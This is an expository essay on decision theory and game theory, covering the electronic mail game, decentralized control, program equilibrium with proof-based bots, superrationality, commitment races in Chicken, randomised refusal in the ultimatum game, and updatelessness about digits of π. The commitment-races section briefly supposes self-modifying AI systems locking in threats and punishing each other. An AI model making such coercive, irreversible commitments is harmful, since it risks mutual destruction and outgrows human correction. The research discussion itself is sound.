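Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even a large number of levels of mutual knowledge may be much less useful than infinitely many. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose A or B, and the world is in state b with a probability of 30% (an illustrative number) and otherwise in state a.

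| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 10 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 10 each |
| They choose differently | −20 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other | −20 for whoever chose B, 0 for the other |

Only Ann learns the state. If it is b, her computer sends a message to Ben's, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent. In state b the computers send 100 messages on average, so Ann and Ben typically know that the state is b, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

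They still can't coordinate on B. In state a, Ann can never do worse by choosing A, so suppose she does. If Ben has received nothing, he is 99.6% sure that the state is a, so he also chooses A. Now suppose Ann has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost or Ben's confirmation did. The chance that hers did is 1/1.99, slightly over one half, because his confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. If her message got lost, Ben will choose A. B is therefore worth at most 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 20 = −5.1 to her, while A is worth at least 0, so she chooses A. Ben can use the same argument about Ann if he has received one message and heard nothing after confirming it, and so on for every number of messages. In Aumann's terms, a chain of worlds that one player or the other can't tell apart leads back to state a.

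The players could coordinate with fewer levels of knowledge, though, if Ann's computer sent one message and Ben's never confirmed it. Ann could choose B in state b, and Ben could choose B whenever he got the message. Ann would be 99% sure that Ben would choose B, so she would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and neither player would have a reason to change their choice. Confirmations give the players more levels of knowledge but make coordination impossible, because somebody is always more than half sure that their own last message never arrived.

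The failure also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose Ann and Ben care only about their total payoff, and under their policy Ann chooses B in state b and Ben chooses B if he has received any message. If Ann gets no confirmation, she expects a total of −0.1 from B and −9.95 from A, so she follows the policy. Two agents with the same aims can therefore have a good equilibrium in this game without common knowledge of the state. But always choosing A is also an equilibrium, so they need some way to select the better one, as in Hi-Lo.

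### A planner who knows only what everyone knows

Engineers face this problem when they design several controllers that have the same goal but observe different things. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solve it by imagining a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share.

In their simplest example, two controllers both see a common signal, and each also sees a private signal of its own. Every signal has two possible values, and each controller has two possible acts. A strategy assigns an act to each of the four combinations of signals that a controller might see, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees only the common signal. She gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule from its private signal to an act. For each value of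 the common signal there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, so she makes 32 comparisons instead of 256. She loses nothing by this, because the expected cost splits into one term for each value of the common signal:

expected cost = P(0) × (cost of the prescriptions for 0, given 0) + P(1) × (cost of the prescriptions for 1, given 1)

In systems that run over time, the controllers share some of their past data. The coordinator uses this shared data to assign probabilities to the state of the system and to the controllers' private information, and then chooses the next prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of strategies for the controllers has an equivalent strategy for the coordinator, and vice versa.

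Nobody has to build the coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) point out in *Decentralized stochastic control* that she uses only information that every controller has, so each controller can do her calculations for itself and then follow its own prescription. In their example, two devices share a radio channel, and a transmission fails if both send at once. Each device knows whether it has a packet to send, and both know the record of past transmissions. When the penalty for transmitting is a fifth of the reward for a success, the best strategy is to let only one device transmit at a time. Except right after the channel has been busy, this is the device more likely to have a packet, given the shared record. If both are equally likely, either assignment is optimal, and the devices need a common tie-breaking rule, as the numbered copies did.

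Engineers also use a "person-by-person" method, in which they improve one controller's strategy while holding the others fixed, and repeat this until changing any one controller's strategy no longer helps. The method can stop at a poor joint strategy, as the two instances did when each asked for $10.

The coordinator's method looks very like UDT 1.1 as McAllister states it, since a controller finds its prescription before it uses its private information. But the two methods differ in some respects:

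| | Coordinator method | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out the plan | Each controller, using only common information | Each instance, without using its input |
| What the plan specifies | A separate rule for each controller, from private information to acts | One mapping for all instances, from inputs to outputs |
| When the agents choose it | At every step, as common information grows | Once |
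| What they update on | Common information | Nothing |
| What their choices can affect | Whatever their acts cause | Also predictions that depend on the mapping |
| Why their plans agree | Same data, model, goal and tie-breaking rule | Same code and prior |

The difference in updating matters in counterfactual mugging. A lone controller has nobody to share information with, so everything it remembers counts as common information. Once it has seen heads, the coordinator drops the tails branch and the controller keeps its $100. The coordinator ignores private information when it chooses a plan, but otherwise it chooses in the moment. This does no harm in the engineers' problems, because the outcome after one common signal never depends on what the controllers would have done after a different one.

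Agents with the same aims don't need to share code to coordinate. Two programs with entirely different code will choose actions that fit together if they have the same data, the same model of the world, the same goal and the same way of breaking ties. They also need to know that they share these things, unless a designer has arranged everything in advance. A controller that only carries out its designer's prescriptions doesn't need to know that the other controllers exist.

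### Programs that read each other's code

If the agents' aims partly conflict, finding the best joint policy isn't enough, because an agent may gain by departing from it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of identical twins, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. By team reasoning, both should cooperate, but each would gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other's cooperation depends on its own.

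Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies one source of assurance. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an act for its owner. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to a different one. For example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and neither could get more than 1 by switching to a different program.

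Tennenholtz proved that this idea extends far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the result is that a program equilibrium can yield a set of payoffs exactly when the players could get those payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, and each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

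CliqueBot needs to know very little, because it only compares two pieces of source code and doesn't have to understand either of them. But it also fails to recognise almost every agent it could safely cooperate with. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that one added comment in the code is enough to make such a program defect, so two communities that wrote the same program in slightly different ways would never cooperate with each other.

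### Cooperation through proof

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each waits for the other and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by having programs look for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

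Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each program does whatever it can show that the other will do, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. □P means that P has a proof.

1. From the way the programs work, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
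2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
3. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever Peano arithmetic proves that □P implies P, it also proves P. So it proves "A and B".

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that the two FairBots form a program equilibrium. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that checks every proof up to a large enough length also cooperates with itself.

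The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, provided that each can prove every theorem of some common, trustworthy system that is strong enough for the argument above. FairBot doesn't need to know the other program's aims or whether it is rational.

But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The second proof requires a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires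 assuming consistency.

| Program | What it must establish about the other program | Cooperates with | Defects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Its text is identical | Exact copies | All others |
| FairBot | It cooperates with FairBot | FairBot, PrudentBot, constant cooperators | CliqueBot, constant defectors |
| PrudentBot | It cooperates with PrudentBot and would defect against a constant defector | FairBot, PrudentBot | CliqueBot, constant cooperators and defectors |

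No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes its particular code. Barasz and colleagues also doubt that their results carry over directly to people or governments, because the programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impractically long calculations. In games with several good outcomes, proof-based programs can turn the original problem into one of coordination or bargaining, but the proofs don't determine which outcome to choose. Two agents may then verify each other's intentions and still disagree about what would be fair.

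It is also hard to prove things about the other program if it is, say, a large neural network. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that only has to run its opponent. With a small probability ε it cooperates without running the opponent, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation has some chance of ending the chain of nested simulations, so they eventually finish, and they cooperate. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε against this one, which is less than it would get by cooperating if ε is below one half.

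Coordinating by simulation is much harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't solve the problem, because a program may need to determine who defected first. In one game from Cooper and colleagues, everyone gets 6 if all cooperate. The second player can get 11 by defecting alone, and falls to 5 only if the first player penalises it and the third also withholds cooperation. But if the second player defects in the first player's simulation, the first player's program can't determine whether the second defected first or was punishing the third.

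Their solution gives every program the same sequence of random numbers. A program uses the sequence to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already happened, and simulates all the players in those rounds with correspondingly shorter versions of the sequence. It can then see the whole history and punish the right player. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimum. Simulation-based programs that don't share a random sequence cannot achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Being able to run the other programs is therefore not always enough, and agents may also need a shared source of randomness, even though it contains no information about any of them.

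### Knowing only that others reason alike

Agents who can't read each other's code may still know that they think in similar ways. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that this can be enough for cooperation, and he called the idea superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts Hofstadter's example. Twenty people get the same letter and must reply C or D without communicating. A reply of C gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a reply of D gives $5 to the person who sends it. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying D than by replying C. But everyone gets $38 if all reply C and only $5 if all reply D.

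The participants can learn from the letter either that they think alike about strange problems or only that they are all highly rational. The second description gives much weaker support for C. If rational people all reach the same answer, they all send C or all send D, but this doesn't settle which is rational. A causal decision theorist can accept that everyone will choose alike and still conclude that everyone will send D.

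An evidential agent can calculate how similar the participants must be for C to be its better choice. Let a be the probability that another participant sends C if the agent does, and b the probability that the other sends C if the agent sends D. C is worth 38a and D is worth 38b + 5, so C is better if a − b is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. If the agent expects each of the others to match its choice with the same probability whether it sends C or D, C is better when that probability is above about 57%.

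In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. Cooperating is better only if the gap a − b exceeds one half, which corresponds to a 75% chance of a match. The donation game needs less correlation because one decision is evidence about 19 other people. No gap is large enough to make a causal agent cooperate, since its reply doesn't affect anyone else's.

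One can object that a − b measures the agent's own information and isn't a fact about the other participants. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that people like itself each have a 90% chance of cooperating or each have a 10% chance. It treats its own choice as a sample of how such people behave, so a is 0.82 and b is 0.18, and it sends C. Now suppose it first sees ten replies from an earlier round with the same kind of people, and seven of them are C. It becomes almost certain that the chance is 90%, and it learns hardly anything more from its own choice. The gap falls to about 0.001, so evidence that the others are probably cooperative leads the agent to send D.

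Two people with different information could therefore disagree about whether the agent should cooperate without either making a mistake. A proof that FairBot cooperates is different, because anyone can check it and further evidence won't weaken it. Oesterheld acknowledges that people usually have other evidence about how those around them will behave, and he thinks superrationality has few consequences for dealings between people on Earth. He applies it mainly to agents in distant parts of the universe, whose choices we can't observe. He also argues for making one's decision procedure updateless. Under the beliefs the agent held before it saw the ten replies, its policy is still strong evidence about what the others will do. But the correlation then depends on which earlier beliefs the agent uses, and other agents may have started from different ones.

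### A decision procedure made of common knowledge

Agents may know more about each other than that they think alike, but less than each other's full code. Nesov has suggested a way to use such partial knowledge. An agent's decision procedure has no natural boundary, since one can count more or less of what the agent knows as part of the procedure and treat the rest as input. For each group of agents that want to coordinate, Nesov would draw the boundary around their common knowledge about one another. This gives them a single shared procedure, which he calls an adjudicator. Each agent lets the adjudicator influence its actions. If the extent of this influence is also common knowledge, the adjudicator can take it into account when it decides.

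Nesov's adjudicator makes Dai's condition easier to meet, because the agents don't need the same code if they all consult one small shared procedure. It also explains how updateless the agents should be. The adjudicator ignores what each agent knows privately, so that they all get the same answer, but it can use any knowledge they share, which makes the calculation more manageable. It resembles the engineers' coordinator, except that nobody needs to have designed the agents to work together.

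However, the agents must be right about what they have in common. On Aumann's definition, ideal agents always know whether something is common knowledge among them, but real agents can be wrong about it. Suppose the best joint policy in the numbering game depends on the weather, and one agent uses a forecast it wrongly thinks the other has seen. The two then consult different adjudicators and may choose incompatible parts. They can't always fix this by talking, since in the electronic mail game no number of messages creates common knowledge. A public event or openly reading each other's code can create it.

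Even a correct adjudicator cannot assign two agents different letters if they have no common knowledge that distinguishes their roles. And if their aims conflict, each agent also needs a reason to obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, each can gain 1 by ignoring an instruction to cooperate. Nesov answers that agents should commit to an adjudicator before they know what it will decide, and that its influence on them should be common knowledge. But it is hard to establish that another agent will obey, and doing so calls for something like the proofs that FairBot looks for. The proposal shows where a shared procedure could come from and comes close to a solution for agents with the same aims, but it mostly leaves open how agents with different aims could trust each other to obey.

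### Which knowledge each case requires

Agents who each choose for themselves can do worse by learning more. This happens to Ann and Ben when their computers confirm messages, and to the evidential agent's group if everyone sees the earlier replies. A team that chooses its best joint policy can't lose this way, for the reason Good gave about free information. What agents must know also depends on how they decide, so the table gives the standard for which each entry holds.

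| Case | Necessary | Sufficient | Merely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | For an individual reasoner, at least a one-third chance that the other chooses High | Common knowledge that both players are team reasoners and see the game the same way | Access to the other's code |
| Same aims, private information | Each agent's own part in a joint policy | Common knowledge of the data, model, goal and tie-breaking rule they share | Further shared data |
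| Prisoner's dilemma with readable programs | Some way to make one's cooperation depend on the other program | Identical texts of the CliqueBot kind, or a proof that the other program cooperates | Knowledge of the other's aims |
| Prisoner's dilemma with similar reasoners | For an evidential agent, a gap a − b of at least one half | For an evidential agent, a gap above one half; for a causal agent, no gap | Knowing why the other reasons alike |

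## Commitment among agents who are all committing

In most of the earlier problems, only one party had anything to gain by committing. The driver in the desert responded to the policy she saw in the traveller, so the traveller benefited from having the right one. But when both parties can commit, the advice to bind oneself early, or to act as one would have bound oneself to act, can ruin both.

### Chicken

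The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a driver assigns probability q to the other swerving, her expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight, so she should go straight if q is above one half. The total payoff is highest when both swerve, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by going straight. In the two equilibria without randomising, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

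Suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, and the other sees it. He can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 4. Her move works because he responds to it. If he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, they crash and both get 0.

Deciding whether to commit is therefore a game of Chicken too. Assume that two drivers who both wait can agree to swerve, so that they get 3 each. If only one commits, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both commit, they get 0 each. These are the payoffs in the table. If each driver thinks the other has a 60% chance of waiting, each expects 2.4 from committing and 2.2 from waiting, so both commit and get 0. If each had put the chance at 40%, both would have waited and got 3.

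### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this incentive is very general among consequentialists, by which he means agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever of them commits first can largely control what the others do.

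Concern for reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist won't hand over his lunch money if he expects doing so to attract more bullies. But reputation may matter too little when the stakes are high. Repeating the game doesn't guarantee protection either, because repeated games have many equilibria, including some in which one party dominates the other.

Each agent has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. If it learns that another driver has already thrown out her steering wheel, its best act is to swerve, and it would have preferred that she learn of its own commitment first. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which players take turns and can either end the game to their own advantage or let the joint winnings grow. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing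 a little earlier than the rest.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the crash and make more sensible commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they do weigh the benefits of further thought, but the pressure to commit early makes them stop thinking sooner than they otherwise would, so they may be much less wise when they commit than they later become. He is mainly worried about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, which would make lifelong commitments easier for them than for people. As an example of the kind of commitment people can outgrow, he mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy.

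In his main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, and years later they meet. The first thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. To see how these can clash, suppose they have $100 to divide and the first system has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system $33.33 and the second $66.67. Each system asks only for what it considers fair, but the demands add up to $116.67, and each sees the other as a bully it has resolved to punish.

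### A race without a clock

The systems in this example could have made their commitments centuries apart. Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" refer to the order in which each agent learns and chooses, and that dates are only a helpful metaphor. It matters only whether an agent already knew of the other's commitment when it made its own. An agent can learn of a commitment by working out what another agent's program will do, even before that program runs.

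An updateless agent can therefore run into the same problem without rushing to commit, because its policy already covers the case in which the other driver goes straight. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". If the policy is to go straight whatever the other driver does, the agent will go straight even when it can see that the other driver won't swerve.

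In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) explains why commitment works well against some opponents and badly against others. Updateful agents choose the best response to an updateless agent's policy, so in Chicken they swerve. But two updateless agents are like people who must write down their decisions at the same time without seeing each other's. Each wants to choose its policy fully understanding how the other will react, and each also wants the other to react to it. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race also leaves them less time to compare policies, which greatly outnumber acts.

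The copies in the numbering game avoided this difficulty because they shared a prior. Different people tend to have similar priors in practice because they have long experience of the same world. But Demski sees no reason to expect two agents who set their experience aside to start with the same beliefs. The agents could learn what to expect of each other through repeated play, real or imagined, but this requires some kind of updating and can still lead to a bad equilibrium.

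The comments on Demski's essay include a case in which greater computing power is a disadvantage. One participant proposed an agent that chooses the act with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 1, so this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Two such agents both swerve and get 3 each. But another participant said he would go straight against it. The agent could simulate him in full detail, but it would then find that he wasn't going to swerve, and would swerve itself. The proposer accepted that someone who trusts the agent's axioms can beat it in this way.

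An updateless agent might have reason to crash into such an opponent, since an opponent who foresaw this would have swerved. To act on that reason, the agent would have to avoid treating its own proof about the opponent as a settled fact. It would have to be updateless about mathematics as well as observations, and nobody in the discussion knew how to build such an agent.

### When to let acts depend on other agents

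Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, made a general argument from this difficulty in 2024. An agent must decide how far its acts should depend on what it learns about others. Other agents may exploit this dependence, but without it the agent may fail to coordinate. The agent must make this choice from its prior, before it knows which kind of opponent it will meet.

In Chicken, a responsive driver does the opposite of what the other driver does, and an unresponsive driver always goes straight. Their payoffs against three kinds of opponent are as follows.

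| Opponent | Responsive driver gets | Unresponsive driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Has committed to going straight | 1 | 0 |
| Foresees the driver's policy and chooses the best reply | 1 | 4 |
| Always swerves | 4 | 4 |

An opponent who foresees the driver's policy will go straight if the driver is responsive, knowing that the driver will then swerve, but will swerve if the driver is unresponsive. So if a is the probability of meeting the first kind of opponent and b the probability of meeting the second, being unresponsive is better whenever 4b > a + b, that is, when b > a/3. A rule that ignores a and b can't give the right answer in every case, and two agents with different histories may assign very different values to a and b.

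Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents can exploit that dependence too, and if it doesn't, the agent has been updateless all along. An agent can update on some kinds of information and ignore others, but it still needs a prior to choose which. Thinking about an opponent's incentives can reveal what the opponent will do, so the agent also has to choose how long to think.

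Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. As with the transparent boxes, they have no reason to avoid looking unless someone punishes them for it. Soto accepted this and said he had exaggerated for effect. But an updateless driver still needs a policy for what to do after looking at the other car, and a policy that is best by its prior may lead to a crash.

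Another commenter doubted that deterministic agents could race to commit, because an agent computing its decision is only finding out what it was always going to decide, however long that takes. Soto agreed that there is a mathematical fact about what each agent will do, but replied that neither agent knows it while deliberating. If an agent believes that choosing to go straight makes the other more likely to swerve, it still has a reason to settle on that choice before thinking further.

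One commenter suggested instead that agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations. By its own standards, an agent would then never be worse off for thinking, and it would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. The commenter was willing to give up some value in rarer problems, such as a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Soto doubted that one can separate calculations from observations so neatly. He also pointed out that agents who didn't follow the rule could still exploit those who did. Demski leans towards a similar view to the commenter's but is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

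Soto personally estimates a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents would easily avoid commitment races. As agents become more capable, they find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. Some people expect sufficient intelligence alone to solve the problem, which Soto compares to expecting a player to get better at beating a copy of itself at Go. He adds that much of the agents' thinking about one another may turn out to be safe in practice.

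In a later exchange with Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, Wei Dai said he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He thought the answer might be a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only described properties that a solution should have.

### Conditional commitments

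One such property is that nobody should gain by bullying the agent. A commenter on Soto's argument proposed a way to achieve this with programs that can read each other, as in program equilibrium. Each program first looks for a joint policy that both consider best for the pair, and does its part if the other will do the same. If they can't agree, it falls back on a policy that is worse for both. Under this policy, it holds the other program's expected payoff slightly below what it considers that program's fair share and, within that limit, maximizes its own.

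Suppose Alice and Bob each submit such a program to play Chicken, and both think it fair that both swerve. The programs find this joint policy and get 3 each. Now suppose Bob instead submits a program that always goes straight. If Alice's program swerves with probability s, Bob expects 4s, which is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating as long as s is below three quarters. So Alice's program swerves slightly less than three quarters of the time. Alice then expects slightly less than 0.75, when always swerving would have given her 1, so she gives up about a quarter of a point to make bullying unprofitable.

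The deterrent works only if Bob can see Alice's fallback before he settles on his own program. If he can't, or if he committed earlier, her refusals only make both of them worse off. The programs also have to use the same standard of fairness. Suppose Bob thinks he has a better claim to the road, and that a coin toss should decide whether both swerve or only Alice does, which would give Alice 2 and Bob 3.5 on average. Alice still thinks they should get 3 each, so they fail to agree and both programs use their fallbacks. Alice's program swerves just under three quarters of the time, which holds Bob to 3, and Bob's swerves just under half the time, which holds Alice to 2.

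If each swerves as often as its limit allows, they crash about one time in eight, and the expected payoffs are about 2 for Alice and 2.75 for Bob. Bob's payoff is lower than it would be under either party's idea of fairness. Both do much better than in a certain crash, but they can also compete over the fallback stage. Given Alice's fallback, Bob would expect nearly 3 by always going straight, which would leave her with about 0.75. The commenter acknowledged that the programs can agree at the first stage only if they have compatible ideas of what is best for the pair.

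Soto mainly doubted the search for a joint policy, because it requires each agent to think about what the other will do. An agent worried about losing bargaining power may refuse to start. The method works if the agents begin with enough confidence that others will do their part, or that thinking about what others will do is safe. Soto also asked why a party with a different idea of fairness wouldn't commit to punishing anyone whose idea was too far from its own.

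Another proposal would make all commitments provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each party decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment, and can base that decision on what the others decide. This could save two drivers who had both promised to go straight without knowing of each other's promise. The proposer admits that the delay would create new races, which further rules would have to manage. The proposal also needs a way to stop parties from making binding commitments outside the system.

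### Randomised refusal

The other remedy is to refuse unfair terms some of the time. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, she accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this can offer $1 and keep $9. She could instead refuse everything below $5, which gives him a reason to offer $5, but she then gets nothing whenever someone offers less.

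Yudkowsky described a less wasteful policy in a work of fiction. If the responder is offered $4, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if she accepts, so his expected payoff is slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, the amount he would be sure to get by offering an even split. In general, if he offers x dollars, with x < 5, she accepts with a probability just under 5 / (10 − x).

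| Offer | Upper limit on the chance of accepting | Responder expects just under | Proposer expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | $3.33 | $5 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $2.14 | $5 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $5 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $0.56 | $5 |

To make the incentive clearer, the responder can keep the probability of accepting further below the limit for worse offers, so that the proposer expects less the more he asks for. By the same reasoning, a driver in Chicken who faces someone who always goes straight should swerve just under three quarters of the time, as Alice's fallback did. If a crash were worse for the bully, the driver would need to go straight less often to deter him.

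Under this policy, committing first gives a proposer no advantage. Even if he irrevocably committed to offering $4 before the responder was born, she accepts that offer with the same probability as she otherwise would. A forum writer who defends the policy would apply it even to a rock with a threat written on it, because making exceptions for opponents who can't change course would lead others to try to make themselves unable to change course.

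A responder who randomises her refusals still needs to commit. Like the blackmailed man, she does better to give in once she has been offered the $4, so she will refuse at the right rate only if she has bound herself or follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that both parties know what each outcome is worth to the other, and that the proposer can foresee the responder's policy. If he expects her to accept everything, he offers $4 and her refusals don't influence him. If she doesn't know what he stands to gain, she can't work out the right probability. The forum writer then advises her to refuse outright, or to accept so rarely that the threat can't have been worth making. This protects her from exploitation but makes mutual loss more common.

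Disagreements about fairness reduce the expected total, but not necessarily by much. Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks that $6 for him and $4 for her is fair, perhaps because he did more of the work. If she thinks an even split is fair, she refuses his offer about one time in six, and together they expect about $8.33 instead of $10. Neither has to regard the refusal as a punishment. But if she thinks her fair share is $8, she must limit his expected payoff to $2. She then accepts an even split just under 40% of the time, and together they expect about $4.

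This also gives her a reason to adopt an exaggerated standard of fairness. A proposer who only responds to her policy does best by offering her the full $8. He can protect himself by applying the same method to her demand and offering $8 only with a probability just under 5/8, so that she expects less than $5. Both then lose, and they are now racing to commit to standards of fairness instead of demands. The policy deters bullies who can see it and share its standard, but someone who committed earlier to a different standard may keep to it.

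Whether to adopt randomised refusal in Chicken still depends on the prior. Let d be the probability that the opponent sees the agent's policy and responds to it in the best way, and suppose every other opponent has irrevocably committed to going straight. Suppose also that the agent swerves if its opponent does. Responsive opponents then swerve too, since bullying would get them slightly less than 3. Ignoring the small margins, the three policies are worth

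- always yielding to a driver who goes straight: 1
- randomised refusal: 3d + 0.75 × (1 − d) = 0.75 + 2.25d
- always going straight: 4d

Randomised refusal is better than yielding if d is above 1/9, but always going straight is better still once d exceeds 3/7. An agent that expects to meet mostly responsive opponents therefore still has a reason to bully them. It loses that reason if enough of them use randomised refusal, because going straight against them is then worth slightly less than the 3 it would get by swerving.

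## Which beliefs a policy should be chosen from

Whether an agent should bully an opponent, yield or refuse at random depends on whom it expects to meet, and an updateless agent has to judge this from its prior. Most of the earlier problems specified the prior. For example, Omega's coin was fair, so the agent began with a probability of one half for each side. No real agent starts with an accurate description of the problem it will face. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) notes that even in counterfactual mugging, the agent is often told only how the coin landed, and whoever applies the theory supplies the even odds.

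If the prior gives heads a probability of h, paying is the better policy when (1 − h) × $10,000 exceeds h × $100, so the agent pays only if h is below 100/101 (about 99%). An agent that has updated on seeing heads assigns h = 1 and refuses to pay, while one that doesn't know what a coin or a predictor is has no useful value of h. The theory needs a standpoint between these two, where the agent understands the situation but doesn't know the result. With a coin, the agent can reach it by setting aside one observation.

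### A digit of π in place of the coin

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a binary digit of π far beyond any the agent has calculated, with 1 counting as heads and 0 as tails. Before doing any calculation, the agent gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950 more than one of refusing. Omega then announces that the digit is 1, and the agent checks the calculation and agrees.

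To ignore a coin toss, the agent imagines a complete world in which the coin landed the other way, and it can use all its reasoning to work out what each policy would yield there. But the agent also learns the digit by reasoning, so if it sets aside the results of its calculations, it can no longer compare policies. For this reason, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats thinking longer as a kind of updating. There is also no complete world in which the digit is 0, because changing the digit would contradict every calculation that yields it. It is unclear how much of the rest of mathematics Omega should hold fixed when it asks what the agent would have done.

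*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why withholding the axioms of arithmetic doesn't keep an agent uncertain if it is a powerful reasoner that expects data to have a short description. The digits of π have a very short description, while a string that follows π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. As an invented example, suppose the reasoner halves a string's weight for each extra bit in its description. It takes about 40 bits to pick out an arbitrary position among the first trillion digits, so the string with that one digit changed gets about a trillionth of the weight of the true digits. The agent would pay only if it gave the other value at least a 1 in 101 chance, so it refuses.

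### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and is also part of UDT 1.01. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor for longer, applies the policy to the resulting beliefs, and takes the act it returns. The agent can use everything it works out later, but only in the way that seemed best given its early beliefs.

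Suppose the agent chooses its policy after a minute and acts after an hour, and Omega's digit takes ten minutes to compute. When the agent chooses, it still assigns each value a probability of one half, so it adopts a policy of paying. It then pays at the hour mark, even though it knows the digit by then. If the digit takes only ten seconds to compute, the agent knows it before choosing a policy and keeps its money.

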